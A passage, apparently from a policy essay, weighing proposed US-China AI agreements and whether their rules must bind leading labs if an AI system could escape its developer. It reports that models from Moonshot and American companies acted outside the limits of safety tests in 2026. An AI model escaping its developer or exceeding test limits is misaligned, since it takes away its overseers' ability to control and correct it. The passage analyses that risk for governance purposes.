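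How much scholars can promise on development depends partly on which risk they want to prevent. Zheng says his proposals aren't meant to constrain either country's AI programme, which is plausible if the danger comes from third parties. If an AI system might escape its own developer, the rules have to apply to the leading laboratories too. The WIC accepts this at least for emergencies, in which it would allow countries to suspend hazardous research and restrict the spread of technology. It doesn't explain how these restrictions would differ from the "technological blockades" it condemns elsewhere, or who would decide that an emergency existed.

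Recent incidents are a reason to take loss of control more seriously. According to Welch, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and American models acted outside the limits of safety tests in 2026. No criminal had to misuse the models, so an agreement that covered only non-state actors would not have applied to these incidents.
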